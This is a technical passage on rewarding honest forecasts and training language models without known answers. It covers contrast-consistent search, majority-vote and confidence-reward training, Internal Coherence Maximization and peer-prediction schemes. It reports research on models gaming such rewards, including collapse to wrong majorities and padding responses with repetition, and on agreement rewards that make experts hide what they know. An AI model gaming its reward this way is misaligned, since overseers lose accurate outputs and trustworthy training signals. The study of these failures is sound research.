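Yuan and colleagues ran a larger experiment with more comparisons. They had GPT-5.1 answer 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions, using web searches. Another model wrote related questions for each one, including its complement ("Will this not happen?"), to form clusters of about seven questions. GPT-5.1 answered those too. They then tried several ways of revising the answers.

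Their main method trains a small language model to read a whole cluster, including GPT-5.1's reasoning, and give a new probability for each question. The training loss combines the Brier loss and consistency penalty described earlier with a penalty for moving far from GPT-5.1's answers. The table compares the results with GPT-5.1's original forecasts, which had a Brier loss of 0.152. The violations are of the rules for complements and for sets of possibilities of which exactly one must happen.

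| Method | Change in Brier loss | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to make the answers consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, no consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, no related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
| Trained model, no reasoning from GPT-5.1 | −2.7% | −82% |

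Projection removed every violation and improved accuracy slightly. The dominance theorem did not guarantee this improvement, because Yuan and colleagues calculated the Brier loss on the original questions alone. Projection also uses information from about six extra forecasts, so the gain may not come from coherence itself. Averaging ten answers to the original question, which takes a similar amount of computing, improved accuracy more but left more than half of the violations in place.

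GPT-5.1 also made its answers fully consistent when told to, but its Brier loss was 4.0% higher than that of the original forecasts. It had to reassess the answers without seeing the evidence and reasoning behind them, which may be why accuracy fell. When the researchers gave it that reasoning and did not require consistency, its Brier loss was 5.8% lower than that of the original forecasts. The 4.0% increase therefore shows that a capable model can make its answers consistent but less accurate, not that requiring consistency caused the decline. The researchers also tested each alternative against their trained model rather than the original forecasts, so they did not test whether the 2.8% improvement or the 4.0% decline was statistically significant.

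The clearest evidence comes from comparing versions of the trained model. Removing the consistency penalty left more violations but did not significantly change accuracy (9.3% and 9.7%, p = 0.70). Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the model still eliminated 82% of the violations but lost most of its gain in accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from the outcomes and the reasoning, while the penalty mainly made the answers agree. Yuan and colleagues value that agreement apart from any gain in accuracy, because contradictory forecasts are hard to use in a decision.

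### Copying the better answer

The trained model improved more on the complement questions, where its Brier loss was 20% lower than GPT-5.1's. Coherence seems to matter more here, because a coherent forecaster has the same Brier loss on a question and its complement, whereas GPT-5.1's loss was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their complements.

GPT-5.1 could have achieved much of the 20% improvement by answering each complement with one minus its answer to the original question. Its loss on the complements would have fallen from 0.176 to 0.152, or by 14%. The trained model reduced it further, to 0.141. Yuan and colleagues give the complement result for their full method, so it does not isolate the effect of the consistency penalty.

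Copying in the other direction would have been just as coherent. If GPT-5.1 had kept its answers to the complements and replaced each original answer with one minus the complement's answer, every pair would still have added up to 1, but its loss on the original questions would have risen from 0.152 to 0.176. A coherence loss gives both versions a perfect score, so finding out that the original answers were better required knowing how the questions resolved.

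## Adding a reward for confidence or agreement

A coherence loss gives the uniform assignment a perfect score. Adding a penalty for hedging changes this, so someone who reports 0.5 for both "rain" and "no rain" does worse than someone who favors one of them. But the combined penalty still depends only on the reports, so the same reports score best whatever the person believes. The added penalty only narrows these from all coherent lists of probabilities to the most confident ones, which may be wrong.

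### Looking for truth inside a language model

An early version of this repair comes from research on language models. A model can give a false answer even though its internal state contains information about the right one, perhaps because it learned to imitate people who share a misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find that information without using any right answers.

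Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They run the model on both texts and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. A *probe*, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, then turns the activations for each text into a number between 0 and 1. Let p be the number for "Yes" and q the number for "No". The researchers choose the weights that minimize the average of this loss over all the questions:

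loss = (p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term squares the amount by which a probe violates the negation check. A probe could make this term zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so Burns and colleagues added the second term to encourage confidence.

| p for "Yes" | q for "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
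| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The hedge in the first row now has a loss of 0.25. But an honest report of 0.7 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.09, which a forecaster could reduce to zero by claiming certainty in either answer. Giving the second term less weight would not change this, because the first term is zero for every coherent pair and so cannot offset even a tiny reward for confidence. The estimate r(1 − r) had the same flaw, since it is also zero when r is 0 or 1.

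Certainty is a reasonable target for questions with a settled answer, like the one about cats. The more serious problem is that certainty in "Yes" and certainty in "No" receive the same score. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their loss does not determine which of the probe's two groups of answers means "Yes". In their tests they used whichever interpretation was more accurate, which requires knowing the right answers.

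They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle reveal whether a probe has true and false reversed. Such a probe would label "cats are mammals" false, "cats are reptiles" true, and "cats are mammals and reptiles" true. The third label contradicts the first, so an extra check could catch the reversal. The check would not catch a probe whose labels describe an invented but possible world.

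Despite these gaps, the method worked fairly well. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that balanced the two options. A probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7%. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the method's accuracy.

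### Every labeling has zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss cannot explain this success. They proved that for any way of labeling the questions "yes" or "no", some probe produces that labeling with zero loss.

The proof takes two lines. Let h be 1 for the questions labeled "yes" and 0 for the rest. The labeling can follow any rule, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Set p = h and q = 1 − h. Then

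(p + q − 1)² = (h + 1 − h − 1)² = 0

min(p, q)² = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second line holds because one of h and 1 − h is always zero. Twenty questions have more than a million possible labelings, and all of them tie for the lowest loss.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q on any set of questions, so that 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.3 and 0.7, leaves a probe's loss unchanged. This holds if the confidence term treats numbers near 0 and near 1 alike, which it does after a small correction that Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula. So for every possible labeling of the questions, any probe has a counterpart with the same loss.

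A real probe can't produce every labeling, since it can only combine the activations in a simple way. Farquhar and colleagues note that their theorems show which probes would do well, but not which one training will find. The result of training depends on the model, the prompt's wording and the optimizer, and they know of no robust reason why any of these should favor the truth.

They tested this by adding distractions. In one experiment, probes had to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones using the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. A random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the others with "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed", some of them perfectly.

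In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a third experiment, the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, but on new texts about companies, almost half gave Alice's wrong answer and the rest gave the right one.

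The effect was weaker in a model further trained to follow instructions, where Alice's opinion had to appear several times before the probes detected it. Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search gave much the same answers as a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores coherence. This suggests that contrast-consistent search originally succeeded mainly because truth was a prominent feature of the activations, and that the loss contributed little.

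### Rewarding the majority answer

Developers now use a similar idea to train models directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If nobody knows the right answer to a question, the developer can have the model answer it many times and reward the answers that match the most common one.

Suppose a model answers A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, and B is correct. Two of its answers match with probability 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. If it always gave the same answer, they would match every time, whether that answer was A, B or C. The reward is equally high in all three cases, so which answer the model settles on depends on its starting probabilities.

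He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how. They consider training with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the current model. If the model fully adapts to the reward in one round, the odds of the majority answer are multiplied by e^(1/β), and the other answers shrink in proportion. If that factor is 2, the example goes as follows:

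| Rounds | A (majority) | B (correct) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Real training moves the model only part of the way toward the majority answer in each round. He et al. prove that the model still ends up always giving the initial majority answer, assuming that this answer stays in the majority and that each update makes it more likely. If B had started at 40% and A at 35%, the same process would have removed the error.

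They also trained a small model on 25 math problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

### Early gains and later collapse

On larger sets of problems, the results are better at first. He et al. trained the same model on about 17,000 math problems, and the majority reward initially matched or beat training on the right answers on three competition benchmarks. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Their most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps but did not prevent it.

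Rewards for confidence failed in cruder ways. Rewarding the probability the model gave to its whole response made the responses very short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led the model to fill its responses with repetition, which is easy to predict.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the collapse of majority-vote training to wrong majority answers. As training went on, fewer of the majority answers were correct, and each wrong one made the next round worse. Training became stable when the researchers left out the questions with wrong majorities, but they needed the right answers to identify those questions. Their practical method obtains the right answers for only 20% of the questions, chosen by a classifier that predicts which answers will help most. This closed much of the gap between majority-vote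 training and training with every answer known.

The early gains are harder to explain than the collapse. If training only strengthened the majority answer to each question, the model could never do better than a vote among its original answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which a model did better. The majority vote over 64 of its answers had 66.4% accuracy on a math test before training and 85.2% after.

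Their explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once. Each training step adds up the adjustments for a whole batch, and a question's own adjustment accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Adjustments toward wrong majority answers largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions, while adjustments toward correct ones reinforce each other because they point in a common direction. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimate that the combined adjustment still made the correct answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

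If each right-or-wrong reward is reversed independently with probability ε, the average adjustment is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. With 30% of the rewards reversed, it is 40% as large but points the same way. On all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested, the expected adjustment from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from right answers, within the margin of error. When they reversed the same share of rewards by a shared rule based on response length, the directions no longer matched.

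This is good evidence that majority votes can teach a model something new about a question, and He and colleagues' results support it. When they trained on 32 problems, nearly all of which had a wrong majority answer, the model still improved on other problems. Over 600 steps, training collapsed with sets of 512 or more problems, but not with sets of up to 128. But the improvement depends on the model's correct answers having more in common than its errors. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail on widely held misconceptions, where the errors also have a common direction. In their experiment, training on the right answers still gave better final results.

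A developer could instead try to prevent collapse by rewarding variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyzes a model of a single question with a reward for agreement and an extra term that pulls the answers toward equal probabilities. With ten possible answers, if the weight on the extra term is below 0.1, the answer that starts as the most probable almost always stays that way. A weight above about 0.28 always leads to the uniform distribution. In between, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. The developer can therefore choose between false certainty and hedging, but no weight favors an answer for being correct.

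Hwang and Hwang prove more generally that a reward for variety that treats all answers alike preserves their order, so it cannot overturn a wrong majority, though it can keep the correct answer from disappearing. In their test on math problems, a bonus for rare answers increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 attempts but reduced the accuracy of a single attempt.

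### Labels that predict one another

The strongest evidence for training without right answers comes from *Internal Coherence Maximization*, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. The method looks for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together in the view of a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The score for a set of labels is

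score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To calculate mutual predictability, the researchers show the model all the labeled examples except one and record the logarithm of the probability it gives to that example's label. They do this for every example and add up the results. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. The contradictions are simple, such as labeling two different answers to the same math problem correct.

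The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the algorithm picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, so that the search does not get stuck. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

| Task | Accuracy without outside labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
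|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (benchmark's labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (benchmark's labels) | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human raters' labels) | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (authors' own information) | |

People managed only about 60% on the last task. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as a version trained with high-quality human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on math and coding. The training data for the Llama models used in the table may have included some of the benchmark answers. The researchers could not check this, but they say Claude's training data did not include the data for the assistant.

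These results are compatible with the theorem, because the pretrained model is part of the score. One of the paper's illustrations has four statements:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Logically, the first two labels must differ, and so must the last two. That leaves four possible labelings, including one that calls lying and cheating harmless. The pretrained model gives the highest score to the labeling that calls honesty and correct code harmless, because it was trained on a great deal of text by people who use "harmless" in its usual sense. The scorer therefore contains information about the world, and the third assumption of the theorem fails.

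The incentive is still to match the pretrained model, just as forecasters had an incentive to match a scorer who rewarded closeness to the scorer's own estimate. Wen and colleagues tested a case where the model lacks the relevant information. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked for labels saying which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems revealed this preference. On the task about misconceptions, the method also fell somewhat short of the benchmark's labels when the researchers used a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

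The starting point matters less here than in contrast-consistent search. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them. The search can recover because the pretrained model that scores the labels stays fixed. In majority-vote training, the model that supplies the votes is also the one being trained, so its errors can compound.

### Coherence as a preference for likely answers

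*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It uses "coherence" in a different sense from the one above, to mean the logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gives to a whole set of answers. A set of answers can obey every law of logic and still have low coherence in this sense.

In the paper's example, a model predicts which sauces someone will choose for burgers and for fries. It gives a probability of 0.3 to mayonnaise on both and 0.175 to mustard on the burger with ketchup on the fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, even though mayonnaise is less likely than mustard on burgers and less likely than ketchup on fries. Picking the most likely answers together can therefore give a different result from picking them one at a time.

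Qiu and colleagues show that preferring likely combinations is a form of *regularization*, the standard practice of penalizing complicated explanations so that a model does not merely memorize its examples. They prove that if someone has N examples with right answers and picks the set of answers that best balances fit and coherence, then with probability at least 1 − δ its accuracy is at least

1 − √( (2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N ), where G = −2 log₂(probability the model gives to the true set of answers) + log₂ e

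For example, with N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the pretrained model gives the true answers a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and about 37% if it gives them 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The guarantee weakens as this probability falls, and without any right answers there is no guarantee.

Another theorem supports choosing the model that best approximates the process that generated the data, which in practice means a pretrained one. Qiu and colleagues note that this choice maximizes only a lower bound on accuracy in bad cases, and that another method could do better in typical ones. They also conjecture, with a heuristic argument but no proof, that optimizing coherence alone can work as well as using the right answers explicitly, because the pretrained model has already learned many of them.

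In their experiment, a small model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school math problems using its other answers. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. In early trials, the answers sometimes narrowed to a small set that was coherent but wrong. The researchers reduced this problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original state, before it had seen any of its own revisions.

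### Combining consistency with right answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train language models for consistency far more widely. Many faults are invisible in a single answer. For instance, a model that changes its answer to suit the user's opinion may look sensible in each conversation, and the problem shows only when we compare conversations. They propose a general score for groups of related answers and argue that specifying how answers should relate to each other is often easier than specifying each answer.

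They combine this score with a loss based on right answers or on rewards from outside the model to prevent "trivial solutions". They warn that a model trained on the score alone could settle into bland answers that never contradict each other. They also suggest applying consistency training late, with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. This protects what the model already knows but, unlike a loss based on right answers, can't correct its mistakes.

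Adding a coherence loss to a strictly proper loss for probabilities leaves honest reports as the only best ones. Suppose a forecaster believes the answer to a question is "yes" with probability 0.7. She reports probabilities p for "yes" and q for "no", and the scorer adds the coherence loss (p + q − 1)² to the Brier losses on the two reports. Only her honest reports of 0.7 and 0.3 minimize the expected Brier losses, and they also make the coherence loss zero, so they remain her only best reports however much weight the scorer gives to coherence.

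If the scorer also adds the confidence term min(p, q)², with equal weight on every term, the forecaster's best reports become 0.76 for "yes" and 0.18 for "no". These reports are neither honest nor coherent, even though the scorer knows the outcome.

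## What can stand in for the outcome

A scorer who knows how every question turned out can combine a strictly proper loss with a coherence loss, and honest reporting is still the forecaster's only optimal strategy. Most scorers who use coherence know much less, but they may be able to look up a few outcomes, consult an unreliable record of them, or ask other people. Any of these can give the forecaster a reason to be honest, but checking outcomes at random requires far fewer assumptions than relying on other people's opinions.

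### Checking a few questions at random

Suppose the scorer collects rain forecasts for hundreds of towns and then picks some at random to check. Each question has the same probability k of a check, and the Brier loss applies only to checked questions. At belief p, the expected loss from reporting r is

k × [(r − p)² + p(1 − p)]

The factor k shrinks the whole expression without moving its lowest point, so r = p is the only best report for any k above zero. A forecaster who believes 0.9 and reports 0.5 raises her expected loss by 0.16k. If the scorer checks one question in twenty, k is 0.05 and the increase is 0.008.

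A scorer who finds this incentive too weak can divide each loss by k, so that every checked question counts twenty times. Hedging then raises the average loss by 0.16, as it would if the scorer checked everything. But an honest report of 0.9 on a checked question now has a loss of 0.2 if it rained and 16.2 if it stayed dry, so a risk-averse person has more reason to hedge. Waggoner and Chen mention checking a small share of answers as a common remedy in systems that cannot verify most of them.

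The scorer can also apply a coherence loss to all the reports, checked or not. Yuan and colleagues' training loss has the same two components. Honesty is the only best policy for a forecaster with coherent beliefs, however small k is, just as when the scorer knows every outcome.

This does not hold for someone whose beliefs are incoherent. Take the earlier forecaster who believes 0.9 for "rain" and 0.3 for "no rain". If she reports a and b, and the coherence loss is (a + b − 1)², the part of her expected loss that she can influence is

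(a + b − 1)² + k × (a − 0.9)² + k × (b − 0.3)²

She does best by lowering each report by 0.2/(2 + k). With k = 0.05, she reports about 0.80 and 0.20, which is almost exactly the projection of her beliefs onto the coherent pairs. If the scorer cuts the weight on coherence to a tenth of k, she reports about 0.88 and 0.28.

The scorer may not mind, since the projection has a lower total Brier loss whatever the weather. But the adjusted reports hide the conflict between her two opinions.

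### Questions nobody will check

In these formulas, k is the probability the forecaster assigns to a particular question being checked. A scorer may check 5% of questions overall, but if the forecaster can see that a question concerns the year 2100 or a policy that nobody adopted, k is zero for that question and only the coherence loss applies. She can report honestly on next week's weather and make up her probabilities for questions like these. A developer who trains a language model this way has the same problem if a question's wording shows that nobody will check it.

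The chance of a check must also be unrelated to the outcome. Suppose the scorer learns about a bank failure with probability k₁ but confirms a bank's survival with probability k₀. The best report is then

r = k₁p / (k₁p + k₀(1 − p))

If the scorer is twice as likely to learn of a failure as of a success, someone who believes the probability of failure is 0.5 should report two thirds. Human extinction is the extreme case because nobody would be left to record it. k₁ is then zero, so anyone who thinks survival is possible does best to report a zero probability of extinction.

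### How far coherence spreads an outcome

The scorer does not have to check a question if its answer follows from answers to checked ones. Suppose a forecaster honestly reports a probability of 0.5 that a football team will win and 0.2 that it will draw, and the scorer may check either report. A win and a draw cannot both happen, so the only coherent report for "win or draw" is 0.7. The coherence loss is enough to keep her honest on that question.

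Most questions are less closely tied. Suppose she honestly reports 0.6 for rain on Tuesday and 0.7 for rain on Wednesday, and nobody will ever check "rain on both days". The "and" check only requires her report on that event to be between 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3 and 0.6. If she thinks the days are independent, her actual probability is 0.42, but any report in that range has a coherence loss of zero. Her reports for "both days" and "at least one day" must add up to 1.3, so a chance that either event will be checked would also settle her report on the other.

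Coherence fixes an unchecked report if its row in the table M, from the discussion of atoms, is a linear combination of the checked rows and a row of ones. Otherwise, a forecaster who gives every atom some probability can change the unchecked report without changing the checked ones by moving probability between atoms. In the questionnaire about fifty cities and every pair of them, no row is such a combination of the others, so none of the 1,275 reports follows from the other 1,274. The scorer therefore needs some chance of checking every one.

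Coherence helps least with questions about the distant future. If an event in 2100 is logically independent of everything that will resolve this decade, a forecaster can report honestly on the near-term questions, give the 2100 event any probability from 0 to 1, and still be coherent.

### Correcting a noisy label

Sometimes the scorer has a label for each question that is often right but not always, like the faulty rain gauge. Let e₁ be the probability that the label is wrong if the event happened, and e₀ the probability that it is wrong if the event did not happen. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, start from any strictly proper rule S and score the report against the label with

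R(r, 1) = [(1 − e₀) × S(r, 1) − e₁ × S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

R(r, 0) = [(1 − e₁) × S(r, 0) − e₀ × S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

To check the correction, suppose the event happened. The label is then 1 with probability 1 − e₁ and 0 with probability e₁, so the average score is (1 − e₁) × R(r, 1) + e₁ × R(r, 0). The two terms containing S(r, 0) cancel. What remains is

S(r, 1) × [(1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀) = S(r, 1)

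because the expression in brackets equals 1 − e₁ − e₀. The same steps give S(r, 0) if the event did not happen. On average, the forecaster gets the score she would have received from someone who knew the outcome.

The formula works for losses too. For a gauge that is right 80% of the time, both error rates are 0.2, and the corrected Brier loss is as follows:

| Report r | Loss if the gauge shows rain | Loss if the gauge shows dry | Average if it rained | Average if it stayed dry |
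|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.74 | −0.09 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | −0.26 | 1.08 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The last two columns are the ordinary Brier losses. The forecaster who believes 0.9 now has a reason to report it, whereas the uncorrected loss would have led her to report 0.74.

The correction makes individual scores noisier. It divides the gap between the two possible scores by 1 − e₁ − e₀, as subtracting one formula from the other shows. The gap becomes 1.67 times as large for the 80% gauge and 50 times as large for a gauge that is right 51% of the time. With the 51% gauge, the scorer needs a great many questions before the averages are reliable.

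The scorer also has to know the error rates. If the gauge is really right only 70% of the time, and the forecaster knows this but the scorer doesn't, she maximizes her expected score by reporting about 0.77 instead of 0.9. For any given outcome, the gauge's errors must also be unrelated to anything else she knows. If she notices that it has jammed on "dry", she maximizes her expected score by reporting 0, even if she is certain of rain.

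### Other forecasters as gauges

A scorer with no gauge can use another forecaster as one. Liu and colleagues pick a peer at random and turn his report into a label. If he reports 0.7, the label is "rain" with probability 0.7. The peer's error rates are unknown, but the scorer can estimate them by asking several forecasters about each of many similar questions and counting how often their labels match. If q is the share of questions on which it rained, then

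- one peer's label is "rain" with frequency q(1 − e₁) + (1 − q)e₀
- two peers' labels are both "rain" with frequency q(1 − e₁)² + (1 − q)e₀²
- three peers' labels are all "rain" with frequency q(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − q)e₀³

Three equations are enough to find three unknowns, except for one ambiguity. Frequencies of 0.62, 0.46 and 0.3608 would result if it rained on 70% of occasions and each label was right 80% of the time, but also if it rained on 30% of occasions and each label was wrong 80% of the time. To choose between these explanations, the scorer needs outside information about whether rain was more common than dry weather.

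With that, and with enough questions and forecasters, honesty is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the peers do, and strictly better if the peers' reports are informative on average. This result assumes that each person uses the same strategy for every question. Liu and Chen prove that honesty cannot be strictly best in this strong sense if people can vary their strategy between questions. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the corrected scores tracked the forecasters' true accuracy better than earlier peer-based methods did.

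The method also assumes that the forecasters' information is independent given the outcome. Suppose instead that everyone reads the same newspaper and repeats its forecast of "rain" or "dry" with complete confidence. The labels always match, so the three frequencies are equal and the equations give error rates of zero. The scorer then treats the newspaper as infallible, and a forecaster who knows better scores worse for disagreeing with it.

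### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced *peer prediction* in 2005. The method uses each person's information to predict another's and pays according to how good the prediction is (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016, *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*). The scorer must know how the two people's information is related.

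Suppose two forecasters, Ann and Bob, each have a barometer that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and that the prior probability of rain is 50%. If Ann's barometer indicates rain, the chance that Bob's does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If Ann's indicates dry weather, the chance that Bob's indicates rain is 0.32. The scorer asks Ann what her barometer shows, converts her answer into 0.68 or 0.32, and applies the Brier loss to that number, using Bob's answer as the outcome.

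If he is honest, she should be honest too. When her barometer points to rain, the truth has an expected loss of 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.218, and a lie adds 0.36² = 0.130. Honesty is therefore an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies that nobody can improve on by changing only their own. But it is one of several:

| What both forecasters do | Expected loss for each |
|---|---|
| Report what the barometer shows | 0.218 |
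| Report the opposite | 0.218 |
| Say "rain" every time | 0.102 |

If one person always says "rain", the other should too, and both then do better than they would by telling the truth. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which people reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one.

His report can replace the weather because it is correlated with the weather and outside her control. Because of the correlation, her belief about rain affects what she expects him to say. If she could choose both reports, she would pick the pair with the lowest loss, as a language model can when it is rewarded for agreeing with itself.

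Karger and colleagues' reciprocal scoring uses the same idea, rewarding forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will report.

Later researchers tried to make the honest equilibrium the most attractive one. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each person for the *mutual information* between the two sets of reports, which measures how much one report reveals about the other. With the two barometers, honest reports share about 0.10 bits per question. If either person always says "rain", the reports share none. Garbling your own reports can lower this amount but not raise it.

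But if both forecasters report the opposite of what they see, their reports still share 0.10 bits of information. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in certain settings, a scorer who doesn't know how people's information is distributed cannot score honest reporting strictly higher than every consistent swapping of the answers. Contrast-consistent search likewise has difficulty telling which of its two groups means "Yes".

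### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, does not require the scorer to know how people's information is related. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The score for the answer is

log(actual share who gave that answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

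Suppose a survey asks drivers whether they have ever texted at the wheel, and 40% say yes, though people predicted about 25% on average. "Yes" then scores log(40/25) = 0.47, and "no" scores log(60/75) = −0.22. "Yes" scores higher, even though fewer people chose it, because it was more common than people predicted.

Honesty is the best strategy if people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Someone who has texted while driving tends to think the habit is more common than others do, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common, and someone who has never done it expects the same of "no". People therefore have a reason to be honest even when they know they are in the minority.

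Prelec's proof requires a very large number of people who share prior beliefs, and it shows only that honesty pays at least as much as any other equilibrium. Others have since adapted the method to small groups. In the other 2016 paper, Kong and Schoenebeck pay each person for agreement and also pay the whole group for disagreement. People who collude agree too much, which lowers the group's total. Honesty then pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except for those that consistently swap the answers.

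### An expert among uninformed peers

All these methods assume something about what the peers know. Waggoner and Chen prove that some such assumption is necessary. If each person's payment depends only on everyone's reports, no payment rule makes honesty strictly best for every arrangement of who knows what.

Their proof needs one awkward arrangement. An expert has seen the radar, so she believes either 0.9 or 0.1. Her peers have seen nothing, and their reports are the same, or follow the same random pattern, whatever the radar shows. The argument has three steps:

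1. Suppose there is an honest equilibrium. When the radar shows rain, 0.9 is then among her best reports.
2. When the radar shows clear skies, her peers' reports have the same distribution as before, so each of her possible reports has the same expected payment as before.
3. A report of 0.9 is therefore still among her best reports, although she now believes 0.1. Honesty is not strictly best.

For the expert, her peers' reports are fixed numbers in the scoring formula, so she faces a reports-only score. Knowing which people were informed would not help the scorer, because the peers' reports would still contain no information from the radar. If peers know a good deal but cannot tell apart two situations that the expert can, their reports likewise give her no strict incentive to reveal which one she is in.

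Simple rewards for agreement can lead an expert to hide what she knows. Here is a weather version of an abstract example from Waggoner and Chen. The weather is dry with probability 0.40, a visible storm is coming with probability 0.25, and a hidden storm is coming with probability 0.35. Ann always knows whether it will rain. Bob can recognize only the visible storm. Each says "rain" or "dry", and both win a point if they agree.

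When Bob sees no storm, he thinks dry weather is slightly more likely than rain (0.40 against 0.35), so he honestly says "dry". When Ann knows that it will rain, there is a 58% chance that the storm is hidden from Bob and that he will say "dry". She should therefore say "dry" too. Once she always says "dry", so should Bob, even when he can see the storm. Both end up forecasting dry weather every time, although it rains 60% of the time and Ann always knows when it will.

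Rewarding agreement can still be useful for obvious questions. In the ESP Game, two players who cannot communicate see the same picture and score points by typing the same word. Players have labeled more than 100 million images this way. Waggoner and Chen explain the game's success by proving that agreement rewards can elicit the best answer based on the players' *common knowledge*, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. That is enough to label a picture of a dog, but not to elicit details that only an expert would notice.

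### Equilibria that reveal nothing

Waggoner and Chen also formalized a long-held suspicion that nearly every method of this kind has an equilibrium in which the scorer learns nothing. In a simpler version of the game, the players have no private information. Any equilibrium of this version is also an equilibrium of the original, because nobody gains by using their private information if everyone else ignores theirs. By Nash's theorem, the simpler version has an equilibrium if each player has a finite list of possible reports. None of the methods published by 2013 avoided this problem.

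Random checks can help, but a small number may not be enough. In the two-barometer example, suppose he always says "rain". With probability k, the scorer grades her against the weather, treating her answer as a forecast of 0.8 or 0.2. Otherwise, the scorer grades her against his report. When her barometer points to dry weather, honesty lowers her expected loss by 0.36 if she is graded against the weather and raises it by 0.36 if she is graded against his report, so she should be honest only if k is above one half. With k = 0.05, checked questions would have to count more than 19 times as much as the others to make honesty her better choice.

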